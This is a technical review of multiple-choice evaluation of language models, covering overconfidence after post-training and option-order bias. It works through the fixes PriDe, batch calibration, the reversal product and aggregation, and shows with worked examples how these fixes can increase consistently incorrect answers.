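They also measured the margin inside the model by applying its final output step to the activations of earlier layers. On confident wrong answers, the top token's margin over the runner-up stayed near zero for most of the network, then exceeded 4 logits in roughly the last 15% of the layers. A margin of 4 logits makes the top token about 55 times as probable as the runner-up. The margin grew in much the same way on confident right answers, so the late jump shows where confidence appears in the network but doesn't explain why an answer is wrong.

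### Preferences for confident text and single answers

Overconfidence may also come from what the preference stage rewards. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Leng and colleagues found that the reward models used in RLHF often score confident responses higher whether or not they are correct. A model trained on such rewards would learn to sound confident. This explains stated confidence well, but its connection to the probabilities the model gives answer letters is less direct. Reward models also can't be the whole explanation, since the Zephyr model became overconfident under DPO, which has no separate reward model, though people's preferences might still favour confident text in the pairs used for DPO.

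Xiao and colleagues, in the same summary, blame "preference collapse", in which training for preferred answers leads the model to neglect alternatives that might be right. Suppose people prefer one answer to another 60% of the time. A model rewarded only for winning such comparisons does best by always giving the first answer, although a probability of 0.6 would match people's preferences. Kadavath and colleagues give a similar reason for the poor calibration of their RLHF models. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, so in practice the collapse is only partial.

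### Teaching the format and changing the answer

He and colleagues suggest that when post-training teaches a model to reply in a certain form, such as giving the letter immediately, it also changes how strongly the model prefers one answer over another. They tested this on Llama 7B with an artificial task in which the model had to find the option containing a given word. The base model got 70% of these questions right. They then trained separate copies in six ways and measured each copy's confidence on MMLU.

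| What training changed | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | Close to the base model with worked examples | Close to the base model with worked examples |
| Choice of option only | Overconfident | Most overconfident |
| Both | Overconfident | Overconfident |

In the DPO version of format-only training, both responses in a pair chose the same option, but the preferred one was "(A)" and the rejected one was "It's (A)". This taught the model to reply with a letter and left its calibration almost intact. Training it to choose the right word made it overconfident on exam questions unrelated to the task.

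This is the most controlled evidence for any of the explanations, because the copies started from the same model and differed only in their training. The effect may arise because the artificial task is easy to master. Near-certainty is justified when the right word is plainly visible among the options, but the model may remain nearly certain on questions where the answer is less obvious. We don't know how much this happens in real post-training, because the data are mainly open-ended conversations in which format and content change together. For that reason, He and colleagues call their training schemes a proof of concept.

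### Current closed models

Almost all of these comparisons use models with published weights, because measuring the effect of tuning requires access to the base version. Outsiders can usually test only the final version of a closed model. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports an ECE of 0.212 for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, before any correction. That is close to the 0.252 it reports for a Llama 3.1 8B model after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. On the income task, GPT-4o mini had an ECE of 0.24 when Cruz and colleagues read its letter probabilities and 0.05 when they asked for a number, so the same model can look well or badly calibrated depending on how its confidence is measured.

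These results are too old to describe models released in 2026, and the recent developer reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked contained no calibration results. Outsiders can rarely use letter probabilities to measure calibration themselves, for the reasons given earlier. People outside the companies therefore largely don't know whether the latest post-training methods still cause the overconfidence seen in open models. The developers have both the base and the tuned versions, so they could repeat the comparison that Kadavath and colleagues made on Anthropic's own models in 2022.

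## How do the fixes for option-order effects work?

Most fixes for option-order effects fit a conjecture by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*. They suggested that a model's answer changes when the model is unsure which of its two or three leading options is right and also favours certain positions in the list. The favoured positions can differ between questions.

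A letter's logit can be treated as the sum of two causes: the model's support for the option's text and its preference for the letter. If Sydney has 0.3 more support than Canberra, and the model prefers A to B by 0.7, then whichever city is at A beats the other at B. If Sydney's lead in support over every other option were larger than the biggest difference in preference between any two letters, the model would choose Sydney in every order, and the question would be consistently incorrect.

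### Evidence for the conjecture

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tested GPT-4 and InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, on five sets of questions. They used the answer key to look for the option orderings that gave the highest and lowest accuracy. GPT-4 normally scored 84.3% on commonsense questions, but reordering the options could lower its score to 71.7% or raise it to 94.6%. The gap between the lowest and highest scores is the share of questions that reordering can switch between right and wrong.

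Neither GPT-4 nor InstructGPT provided probabilities, so the evidence that they were uncertain is indirect, and it is weaker than it looks. The gap was larger on sets where the models made more errors, but the flip cap automatically produces some of that pattern. Reordering also affected InstructGPT on more than 60% of the questions where it affected GPT-4. But it affected InstructGPT on an average of 61% of all questions, ranging from 43% to 74% across the sets, so chance alone could explain the overlap. When asked whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, the models answered yes for over 94% of the affected questions. No such figure is available for unaffected questions, where they might have answered yes just as often.

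To test for a position preference, the experimenters had each model rank the options, then removed all but its top two without changing their order. The right answer was in GPT-4's top two on 95.1% of the commonsense questions, yet its accuracy with two options was 84.2%, almost the same as with all five. Most of its errors therefore came from choosing wrongly between its top two. Either a position preference or a firm belief in the wrong option could explain these errors.

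Tests that changed where the options appeared give better evidence. Moving only the top two options to the positions that most favoured one of them, then swapping the two, reproduced 20% to 72% of the original gap. Keeping the top two next to each other and reordering the rest left 0.9% to 38% of the gap. The first percentage was higher than the second in seven of the ten combinations of model and question set.

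Ok and colleagues could read the probabilities of their open models, and their results support both parts of the conjecture. As described earlier, the top option had only a small lead on flipping questions, and this also held among questions that a model got wrong in every ordering. The model's answers to flipping questions also leaned towards the letters it favoured in a separate sample of questions. Ok and colleagues leave open whether uncertainty inside the model causes the flips.

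### Letters or positions?

Researchers disagree about whether models are biased toward certain option letters or certain positions in the list. Zheng and colleagues measured how much a model's accuracy varied with the letter assigned to the right answer. For gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 points with the normal prompt and 5.1 when they shuffled only the letters. It fell to 1.0 when they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option. They concluded that letters were the main cause, and criticised Pezeshkpour and Hruschka for not testing letters separately.

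*Unveiling Selection Biases* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2024) counted changed answers instead. Reversing only the letters changed 24.2% of GPT-3.5's MMLU answers, and reversing the options with their letters attached changed 31.0%. Three commercial models were more sensitive to position than to letters in 17 of 18 comparisons. Both findings could be right, because if the favoured position varies between questions, its effects can cancel out in Zheng and colleagues' measure and still change many individual answers.

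Zheng and colleagues found that removing the option letters usually lowered accuracy, so it isn't a practical fix. Telling gpt-3.5-turbo that the options had been shuffled didn't help either. The methods below treat a preference for a letter and a preference for its position as a single bias.

### Prior correction with PriDe

Zheng and colleagues' method, PriDe, assumes that the probability a model gives a letter has two separate factors:

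p(letter i) ∝ prior(letter i) × belief(option at letter i)

The prior is the model's preference for an option's letter, and the belief is its support for the option's text. The assumption is that the belief doesn't depend on the order of the options and the prior doesn't depend on which option has that letter.

To estimate the prior, the tester runs a small share of the questions, such as 5%, under all K rotations. For each question, the tester averages each letter's log-probabilities over the rotations. Every option appears at every letter once, so the model's beliefs about the options add the same amount to each average, and any difference between the averages comes from the prior. A softmax turns the averages into a prior for that question, and the tester then averages these priors over the sampled questions. The tester runs each remaining question in only one order, divides its letter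 probabilities by the averaged prior, and renormalises.

Suppose a model's beliefs about the Australian question are Canberra 0.3, Sydney 0.4, Melbourne 0.2 and Perth 0.1, and its preferences for A, B, C and D are in the ratio 8:4:2:1. It would then give these probabilities:

| Ordering | A | B | C | D | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Canberra 0.533 | Sydney 0.356 | Melbourne 0.089 | Perth 0.022 | Canberra |
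| 2 | Perth 0.267 | Canberra 0.400 | Sydney 0.267 | Melbourne 0.067 | Canberra |
| 3 | Melbourne 0.533 | Perth 0.133 | Canberra 0.200 | Sydney 0.133 | Melbourne |
| 4 | Sydney 0.711 | Melbourne 0.178 | Perth 0.044 | Canberra 0.067 | Sydney |
| Estimated prior | 0.533 | 0.267 | 0.133 | 0.067 | – |

Dividing the first row by the prior gives 1.00, 1.33, 0.67 and 0.33, which renormalise to 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the model's beliefs. The other three rows give the same result. The correction has therefore worked as intended, but the model now gives the same wrong answer, Sydney, every time.

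In practice, corrections are less exact because testers estimate the prior from other questions. If the tester had estimated a flatter prior of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the corrected answer would still be Canberra in the first ordering and Sydney in the fourth. In Ok and colleagues' tests, PriDe stopped some questions from flipping but made almost as many others start. The remaining flips may come from estimation error, from letter preferences that differ between questions, or from a failure of the assumption. Their experiments don't separate these causes.

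PriDe can reduce a model's overall preference for a letter without reducing flips. Over a full set of rotations, a question that doesn't flip contributes one answer to each letter, so only flipping questions can make the totals uneven. If 40% of four-option questions flip and half of the answers to those questions are A, then A receives 0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 50% = 35% of all answers. Spreading the answers to the flipping questions evenly over the letters would lower A's share to 25% but leave the flip rate at 40%. Ok and colleagues prove that the unevenness of the totals always equals the flip rate times the unevenness among flipping questions. Prior correction mainly reduced the unevenness among flipping questions.

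### Other estimates of the prior

*Calibrate Before Use* (2021) introduced contextual calibration, which estimates the model's prior by replacing the question with something meaningless, such as "N/A". The tester then divides the model's probabilities for real questions by its probabilities for this prompt. On a news-classification task without worked examples, the method raised the accuracy of a 175-billion-parameter model from 43.9% to 73.9%.

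This correction can fail when the supposedly meaningless prompt itself favours one answer. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) describes a task in which the model must judge whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both, the two texts match, and the model leans towards "yes". The correction then penalises "yes" on every example, and the accuracy of PaLM 2-S, a Google model, fell from 81.2% to 56.9%.

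Zhou and colleagues' alternative, batch calibration, corrects for the model's average score for each label over a batch of real questions. It needs no answer key and no extra model calls, and about ten questions gave good results. But a high average for C could mean either that the model prefers C or that C is often right. If 40% of the correct answers were at C, a knowledgeable model with no letter preference would also have a high average for C, and the correction could turn right answers that won by a small margin into wrong ones. PriDe avoids this problem by rotating the options.

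*RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) uses a sample of questions in which each answer is correct equally often, so the sample needs an answer key. It averages each letter's log-probability over the sample, then subtracts that average from the letter's log-probability on every other question. A sample of 100 questions was generally enough. On one set of yes-no questions, RBCorr raised the accuracy of the base Llama 3.1 8B from 59.0% to 87.9%. On four groups of MMLU subjects, RBCorr and batch calibration each changed the same model's accuracy by less than one point, while contextual calibration lowered it by 9.5 to 14.0 points.

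The evidence is mixed on whether a prior can be reused with other datasets, models or prompts. Zheng and colleagues found that PriDe's estimates carried over reasonably well between MMLU subject areas and ARC, though accuracy fell slightly when the subjects were very different. They recommend re-estimating the prior when the material changes. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the original accuracy gain and the original reduction in bias. Only 22% of transfers between datasets passed, and 10% of transfers between models or between prompts. This test is strict, especially where the original gain was small enough for noise to decide the result. Still, corrections taken from another model or prompt made bias slightly worse on average, so a prior is safest with the model and prompt that produced it.

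### Aggregation over orderings

Aggregation doesn't need an estimate of the prior. The simplest version is a majority vote, which works even when the model returns only text. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka asked each question with its options in ten random orders and took the option the model chose most often. Accuracy rose by 1 to 8 points for InstructGPT and by 0 to 2 points for GPT-4.

A second version averages each option's probability over the orderings and picks the highest, which can give a different answer from the vote. In the worked example, Canberra wins the vote with two of the four answers, but averaging picks Sydney. The average probabilities are 0.367 for Sydney, 0.300 for Canberra, 0.217 for Melbourne and 0.117 for Perth. Canberra wins the vote partly because this model favors earlier letters and rotations don't balance which of two options comes first. Canberra comes just before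 Sydney in three of the four rotations.

Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs*, average over all K! orderings of the K options, a method they call majority voting. The result can't depend on the original ordering, because every ordering leads to the same complete set. Averaging over only the K rotations guarantees the same answer only when the starting ordering is a rotation of the original. Any other ordering, such as the reverse, gives a different set of rotations and possibly a different answer.

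Zheng and colleagues found that averaging over rotations flattened the probabilities and sometimes changed answers the model had given with high confidence. PriDe mostly changed low-confidence answers, usually to one of the model's original top two options.

Testers can also combine the two approaches. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) describes AnyJev, which divides out a prior over labels and then averages log-probabilities over all rotations of the options. On two tasks with 20 options, the flip rate fell from 0.33 to 0.14 and 0.18, but each question took 20 model calls.

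### The reversal product

Wei and colleagues use two orderings, the original and its reverse. They multiply each option's two probabilities and pick the option with the largest product. In the worked example, Canberra has a probability of 0.533 at A in the original ordering and 0.111 at D in the reverse, so its product is 0.059. Sydney has 0.356 at B and 0.296 at C, so its product is 0.105 and the method picks Sydney again.

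Reversing the options swaps A with D and B with C. The product therefore combines the model's preferences for A and D for any option that starts at either letter, and its preferences for B and C for the other two options. The method removes a letter preference only if these two combined preferences are equal.

| Preference | Ratio A:B:C:D | A × D | B × C | Effect of the reversal product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
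| Steady drift from A to D | 8:4:2:1 | 8 | 8 | Removes it |
| Alternating letters | 2:1:2:1 | 2 | 2 | Removes it |
| Outer letters over inner ones | 2:1:1:2 | 4 | 1 | Leaves it |
| A only | 2:1:1:1 | 2 | 1 | Leaves a preference for A and D |

Ok and colleagues checked this by adding preferences of known shapes to their models' stored logits. Adding a front-to-back or alternating preference changed none of the reversal product's answers, but adding a preference for outer over inner letters did affect them. PriDe largely removed preferences of every shape they tried. On four-option questions, the part of the models' own preferences that survives reversal was on average about half as large as the whole preference.

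The product also changes the probabilities. When it removes the letter preference completely, each product is proportional to the square of the model's belief. Anyone who renormalises the products and uses them as confidence will therefore see Sydney rise from 0.40 to 0.53 without any new evidence. Taking the square root of each product before renormalising restores 0.40.

Wei and colleagues could apply the product only to GPT-3.5, because their other models didn't provide probabilities. For those, they kept the model's answer to the original ordering unless it was the letter the model chose most often. In that case, they used its answer to the reversed ordering. This helped on most benchmarks for the stronger models but usually lowered accuracy on Winogrande, which has only two options per question.

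### Costs and guarantees

The table counts model calls per question and assumes that the model gives the same output whenever the tester repeats a prompt.

| Method | Calls, 4 options | Calls, 10 options | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | 1, plus 1 per prompt format | 1, plus 1 per prompt format | Equal letter probabilities on the meaningless prompt |
| Batch calibration, RBCorr | 1 | 1 | Equal average scores for all letters on the sample |
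| PriDe with a 5% sample | 1.15 | 1.45 | The same answer in every ordering, if its assumption holds and its prior is exact |
| Reversal product | 2 | 2 | The same answer for an ordering and its reverse |
| Vote over 10 random orderings | 10 | 10 | Nothing exact, since another ten orderings may give another winner |
| Average over rotations | 4 | 10 | The same answer for every rotation of an ordering |
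| Average over all orderings | 24 | 3,628,800 | The same answer for every ordering |

Guda and colleagues reduce the computation needed for aggregation. Because the question comes before the options, they can process its text once and reuse the result for every ordering. For a 60-token question with 40 tokens of options and four orderings, this saves 180 of 400 tokens, or 45%. They report savings of up to 54.4%. They also train models to answer consistently, which avoids the extra calls when the model is used.

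None of these guarantees concerns accuracy. RBCorr uses an answer key to balance its sample, but every method uses only the model's own outputs to choose an answer. In the worked example, PriDe, averaging and the reversal product all choose Sydney because the model's belief in it is slightly stronger than its belief in Canberra. If the two beliefs were swapped, the same steps would lead PriDe and the reversal product to choose Canberra. In practice, Ok and colleagues found that the reversal product raised both accuracy and the share of questions the model consistently answered incorrectly.

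## Why can those fixes increase consistently incorrect answers?

When the answer to a question stops flipping between option orderings, it becomes either consistently correct or consistently incorrect. Prior correction and aggregation choose that answer without using the answer key, usually the option whose text the model supports most. If that option is wrong, a model that was right in some orderings becomes wrong in all of them.

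Suppose a model gives the texts of the Australian options weights of 0.5 for Sydney, 0.4 for Canberra, and 0.05 each for Melbourne and Perth. The letter A doubles the weight of the option it holds, and the other letters have no effect. Dividing each weight by the total for its ordering gives these probabilities:

| Option at A | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Perth | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
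| Canberra | 0.571 | 0.357 | 0.036 | 0.036 | Canberra |
| Perth | 0.381 | 0.476 | 0.048 | 0.095 | Sydney |
| Melbourne | 0.381 | 0.476 | 0.095 | 0.048 | Sydney |
| Sydney | 0.267 | 0.667 | 0.033 | 0.033 | Sydney |
| Average | 0.400 | 0.494 | 0.053 | 0.053 | Sydney |

Before either fix, the model is right in one of the four rotations. Exact prior correction restores probabilities of 0.5 for Sydney and 0.4 for Canberra in every rotation, and averaging gives 0.494 and 0.400. After either fix, the model gives the wrong answer, Sydney, in all four rotations.

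Suppose a benchmark has 40 questions like this one and 60 with the two largest weights swapped, so that the right option has 0.5 and the strongest wrong option has 0.4. The model gets each of those 60 right in three rotations and misses it only when the strongest wrong option is at A.

| | Before | After either fix |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55% | 60% |
| Flip rate | 100% | 0% |
| Consistently correct | 0% | 60% |
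| Consistently incorrect | 0% | 40% |

Accuracy and the consistently incorrect share can rise together because the model already answered the flipping questions wrong part of the time. Let a be the average accuracy, before the fix, on the questions that stop flipping, and p the share of them that settle on the right option. Accuracy on those questions changes by p − a, and a share 1 − p of them become consistently incorrect. Here p is 0.60 and a is 0.55, so accuracy rises by 5 points and the consistently incorrect share rises by 40. If the two groups of questions swapped sizes, p would be 0.40 and a would be 0.45, so the same fix would lower accuracy from 45% to 40% and leave the model consistently incorrect on 60% of the questions.

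The fix also makes the model appear more confident if a tester measures confidence by agreement across orderings. Before the fix, the most common answer to each question came up in three of the four rotations, and afterwards it comes up in all four. Agreement therefore rises from 0.75 to 1, which makes the model badly overconfident, since only 60% of those answers are right. The average probability of the chosen option is still only about 0.49, which is below the model's accuracy, so by that measure the model is underconfident.

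### Neither fix repairs a consistent error

Aggregation over the tested orderings can create consistently incorrect answers but can't remove any. If Sydney has the highest probability in every ordering, it also has the highest average and the largest product, and it wins any vote. Consistently correct answers also stay correct, so any gain in accuracy has to come from questions whose answers changed with the ordering.

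Exact prior correction has the same limitation if PriDe's assumption holds. Suppose the model gives Sydney a higher probability than Canberra in all four rotations. Multiplying each city's four probabilities then gives Sydney the larger product. Each city appears once at each letter, so both products contain the same four letter preferences, and the model must favor the text "Sydney" over "Canberra". Sydney therefore still has the higher probability after the correction removes the letter preferences.

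Real corrections are less exact, and the reversal product also uses orderings outside the four rotations. So both methods can make the answers to some stable questions flip, including some that were consistently incorrect.

### How much the share rises

Ok and colleagues measured these changes on their ten benchmarks with at least three options. They left out the two-option benchmarks because reversing two options gives the same order as rotating them. They used 5% of the questions to estimate the priors and compared the methods on the remaining 95%. In the table, the second and third columns are shares of all questions, and the last two are changes in percentage points.

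| Method | Stopped flipping | Started flipping | Settled wrong, of those that stopped | Accuracy | Consistently incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriDe | 3.5% | 2.7% | 38% | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Batch calibration | 2.6% | 1.3% | 39% | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Reversal product | 15.9% | 0.9% | 39% | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversal product | 16.7% | 1.0% | 39% | +2.9 | +6.6 |
| Batch calibration, then reversal product | 16.9% | 0.9% | 39% | +2.9 | +6.8 |

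Most of the increase comes from aggregation because it stops more flips. The reversal product stops four to six times as many as either correction does, but with every method, about two in five of the questions that stop flipping end up on a wrong option. With the reversal product, 15.9% of questions stop flipping, and 39% of those end up wrong. That is 6.2% of all questions, which matches the whole rise in the consistently incorrect share. The flip rate fell by 15.0 points overall, so the consistently correct share must have risen by about 8.8 points.

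Accuracy rose by only 2.8 points because the model had already answered many of these questions correctly some of the time. If the whole gain came from questions where the model's answer stopped flipping, its accuracy on them rose from roughly 44% to 61%.

With PriDe, the model's answers to about 1.3% of questions stopped flipping when the options were reordered and settled on a wrong option, but the consistently incorrect share grew by only 0.3 points. Answers to roughly 1% of questions must therefore have changed from consistently incorrect to flipping. The model may now answer those questions correctly in some orderings, or it may only be switching between two wrong options.

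Applying a prior correction before the reversal product raised accuracy by 0.1 points and consistent errors by 0.4 to 0.6 points. The combination is a poor tradeoff by these two measures, but it has other benefits, described below.

### Which questions settle on a wrong option

For a four-option question, the reversal product uses eight orderings, the four rotations and their reverses. Ok and colleagues found that in nine out of ten newly consistent errors, the model had already chosen the same wrong option more often than any other across those orderings, as it did with Sydney in the worked example. So aggregation mostly makes the model consistently give a wrong answer it already tended to choose.

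On 38% of these questions, the model had been wrong in every rotation before aggregation and had only switched between wrong options. This 38% accounts for roughly 2.3 of the 6.2 points, and aggregation lost no correct answers there. The other 3.8 points or so come from questions that the model had answered correctly in at least one rotation.

Ok and colleagues also measured the gap between the top two probabilities in the original ordering. It averaged about 0.42 on the newly consistent errors, compared with 0.48 on questions that became consistently correct and 0.60 on questions that were consistently incorrect from the start. The 0.42 gap is the smallest of the three but still isn't small, and letter preference may account for part of it. In the worked example, Sydney leads Canberra by 0.40 when Sydney is option A, although its text gives it an advantage of only 0.1.

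Ok and colleagues selected the questions by their outcome, so these comparisons show where the answers ended up but don't establish why. They read the answers from letter probabilities, so the effect could differ when a model reasons in writing, and they used mostly English benchmarks. They also don't report the share of consistently incorrect answers before the fixes, so we can't tell whether 6.2 points is a modest or large increase relative to that share.

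Some of the new errors would fail a stricter test of consistency. For a smaller group of models and benchmarks with probabilities for all 24 orderings, Ok and colleagues checked whether answers that were stable over the rotations stayed stable over other balanced sets of four orderings. Without any fix, 14.6% of the stable questions flipped in another set, compared with 4.6% after the reversal product.

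### Averaging over every ordering

When a tester averages over all K! orderings, no question flips, and the equation from the flip cap reduces to:

consistently incorrect share = 1 − accuracy

Guda and colleagues didn't count consistent errors, but their results allow a partial check of this effect on other questions. On MedMCQA, averaging over the orderings raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B from 37.0% to 38.4%, so the model was consistently incorrect on the other 61.6% of the questions. Before averaging, reversing the options changed 81.3% of its answers, so it could have been consistently incorrect on at most 18.7%. Averaging therefore raised accuracy by 1.4 points but at least tripled the share of questions on which the model was consistently incorrect.

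On QASC, a set of school science questions with eight options, the same averaging raised Llama's accuracy from 48.9% to 83.7%, leaving at most 16.3% of the questions consistently incorrect. The number of new consistent errors depends heavily on how often the model's overall preference is right, and Llama's was evidently right much more often on QASC than on medical questions.

Averaging raised accuracy in 11 of Guda and colleagues' 12 combinations of model and dataset. In the other, Phi-2 on ARC-Challenge, accuracy fell from 55.2% to 45.5%. Under the formula, accuracy falls when questions settle on the correct answer less often than the model used to choose it. However, some of the paper's figures differ between tables. Phi-2's accuracy on QASC before any fix is 63.0% in one table and 15.8% in another. The Llama figures used above are the same in both, apart from rounding.

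### Bias scores that ignore correctness

A researcher who relies on a bias score can miss these errors entirely. Guda and colleagues propose the permutation bias metric, or PBM, which measures how much each option's probability varies when the options change order. For one question with K options:

PBM = (1/K) Σⱼ Var(pⱼ)

Here pⱼ is the probability of option j, and the variance is over the orderings. The Australian question has a PBM of about 0.006 over the four rotations in the worked example. Either fix reduces this to 0, because Sydney's probability no longer depends on the order.

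The model in that example has five perfect bias scores after either fix, although it gives the same wrong answer every time on 40% of the questions.

| Score | What it measures | Uses the answer key | Value after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Questions whose answer changes across the orderings | No | 0 |
| Fluctuation rate | Questions whose answer changes when the options are in reverse order | No | 0 |
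| PBM | Variation in each option's probability | No | 0 |
| Pooled standard deviation | Unevenness of the letters chosen over all rotations | No | 0 |
| RStd over all rotations | Variation in accuracy with the letter of the right option | Yes | 0 |

RStd is 0 even though it uses the answer key, because the model gets 60% of the questions right whichever letter the right option has. A model that was always wrong in the same way would get the same five scores, even though its accuracy would be 0% at every letter.

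PBM doesn't require an answer key, which Guda and colleagues present as an advantage because researchers can apply it to questions without known answers. That is reasonable for measuring sensitivity to order. They also suggest using PBM to compare the difficulty of datasets, because it was highest on MedMCQA, where the models were least accurate. That works less well after a fix, because averaging brings PBM to 0 on every dataset, however many questions the model still gets wrong.

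### Training on agreement alone

Several groups have trained models to give answers in a single call that don't depend on the order of the options. Liusie, Fathullah and Gales (2024), in *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing*, average a large model's probabilities over all orderings and train a small model to reproduce the averages. The training needs no answer key. On the Australian question, the small model would learn to give Sydney 0.49 and Canberra 0.40 in every order. If it learned this perfectly, it would be consistently incorrect, but its probabilities for the two cities would still be close.

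Guda and colleagues' method, LoRA-1, could remove that indication too. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. LoRA-1 uses the smallest version and trains it to minimise:

loss = variation across orderings + λ × entropy

The first term is a version of PBM that uses log-probabilities. A model could bring it to 0 by giving every option a probability of 0.25 in every order, so Guda and colleagues added the second term. Entropy is 0 when one option has all the probability, so this term rewards the model for concentrating probability on a single option. They set λ to 0.1.

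Neither term in the loss depends on which option is right. The loss reaches its minimum of 0 when one option has a probability of 1 in every order, whether that option is Canberra or Sydney. A model that began with a slight preference for Sydney could therefore lower its loss by becoming certain of Sydney. It would then be consistently wrong and overconfident.

The published results include both good and bad outcomes. LoRA-1 raised accuracy by an average of 20% relative to the original models. For Llama 3.2 3B, the contrast between two datasets is especially clear:

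| | MedMCQA, before → after | QASC, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| PBM | 0.0167 → 0.0000 | 0.0046 → 0.0026 |
| Answers changed by reversing the options | 81.3% → 21.2% | 65.4% → 12.6% |
| Accuracy | 37.0% → 32.1% | 48.9% → 95.1% |
| Same wrong answer in both orders | at most 18.7% → at least 46.7% | at most 34.6% → at most 4.9% |

The last row follows from the two above it. On MedMCQA after training, 78.8% of the answers stayed the same when the options were reversed, and at most 32.1% were right both times, so at least 46.7% were the same wrong answer both times. Guda and colleagues don't report these shares of consistent errors, and comparing two option orders is a weaker test than comparing all 24.

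The MedMCQA result may also not reflect growing certainty. The PBM rounds to 0, so the probabilities hardly moved, yet one answer in five still changed. On the questions where it changed, the leading options probably had almost equal probabilities, which is close to the outcome the entropy term was meant to prevent.

### Rewarding both agreement and correctness

*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also uses the answer key. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model generates several replies to each prompt and training makes the replies with above-average rewards more likely. The permutation-aware version, PA-GRPO, compares replies across orderings of the same question. For a four-option question, it uses the four rotations and one reverse order, with eight replies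 to each, or 40 in all.

A reply earns 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. It also earns λ if it chooses the option that is most common among the 40 replies, and −λ otherwise or if there is a tie. Small rewards for length and format complete the total. Without those small rewards, the four possible totals are:

| λ | Right, most common | Right, less common | Wrong, most common | Wrong, less common |
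|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 1 (default) | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 | −3 |

Suppose 25 of the 40 replies choose Sydney and 15 choose Canberra. At the default setting, all 40 earn 0, so the main rewards don't favour Canberra, and at λ = 2 they favour Sydney.

Zheng and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B on each candidate training question with the options in more than one order, and kept only the questions on which its answer changed. This removed the questions that Llama consistently got wrong in that check, so the training mainly taught models how to choose between answers when their choice changes with the order.

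Consistent errors can be calculated for the paper's judging tests, though the paper doesn't report them. In these tests, a model sees two replies to a prompt in both orders and chooses the better one each time. Zheng and colleagues give the share of pairs on which the model made the same choice both times and the share on which it was right both times. Subtracting the second share from the first gives the share on which it was consistently incorrect.

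| Model and test | Accuracy | Flip rate | Consistently incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MT-Bench | 59.6% → 77.6% | 74.8% → 12.0% | 3.0% → 16.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench | 60.5% → 71.0% | 68.5% → 17.3% | 5.3% → 20.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, JudgeBench | 43.9% → 60.1% | 54.5% → 30.0% | 29.0% → 24.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, RewardBench | 85.4% → 90.5% | 15.7% → 7.9% | 6.8% → 5.5% |

The consistently incorrect share rose in seven of the 12 combinations of model and judging test and fell in the other five. The largest increases were for Llama, which had flipped on most pairs before training. The falls show that training with an answer key can correct errors that were already consistent, which averaging over the tested orderings cannot do. Small changes are uncertain because in several rows the printed accuracy differs by a few points from what the other two figures imply.

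The agreement reward seems to be only a minor cause of the increases. On MT-Bench, ordinary GRPO without that reward raised Llama's share of consistently incorrect answers from 3.0% to 15.2%, and adding the reward raised it to 16.6%. Increasing λ from 0.5 to 2 in the full method raised the share only from 16.6% to 18.1%. Most of the new consistent errors arose because training turned many flips into consistent answers, even when it rewarded only correct answers, length and format.

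For its four-option tests, the paper defines consistency as the average share of the 24 orderings of the options that produce a model's most common answer. This average and the model's accuracy aren't enough to calculate the share of questions it consistently gets wrong. The paper also reports the accuracy of a majority vote, which rose from 57% to 75% for Llama on TinyMMLU, a short version of MMLU. Llama was therefore consistently incorrect on at most 25% of those questions after training.

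### The case for aggregation

The best argument for aggregation is that it usually raises accuracy. Liusie and colleagues averaged over all orderings with four models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, on three sets of multiple-choice questions and four tests of judging summaries. Accuracy rose in all 28 combinations, by between 0.1 and 9.9 points. The models are old, but aggregation also raised accuracy in Ok and colleagues' tests of newer ones.

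Aggregation also makes comparisons between models more reliable. Ok and colleagues checked how often two models swapped rank on a benchmark when the answer options rotated. Without any fix, 15.4% of model pairs did. The reversal product reduced this to 10.6%, while PriDe and batch calibration did not reduce it.

They also moved the right option to each letter in turn and measured the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy. The gap averaged 16.7 points without a fix, 9.6 with PriDe and 8.2 with the reversal product. Combining a prior correction with the reversal product reduced it to about 5 points, which is the main reason to combine them despite the extra consistent errors.

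A rise in the consistently incorrect share therefore does not show that a fix has made a model worse. In the worked example, the fix concentrated the errors on fewer questions, but the overall error rate fell from 45% to 40%, so a person who asked each question once would get fewer wrong answers on average. A person who reorders the options to find doubtful answers would be worse off, because the remaining wrong answers no longer change with the order.

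## Do better-calibrated confidence scores remove confident errors?

A tester could still catch a wrong answer that the model gives in every ordering of the options if the model gave it low confidence. But most methods that improve calibration only lower the confidence scores of wrong answers, though methods that alter the prompt or the training can also change the answers. For someone who checks low-confidence answers, lower scores help only if the wrong answers end up with lower confidence than the right ones.

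### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number, the temperature T, before the softmax:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose the four options of a question have logits of 4, 1, 0 and 0.

| Temperature | Top option | Second option | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.997 | 0.002 | below 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
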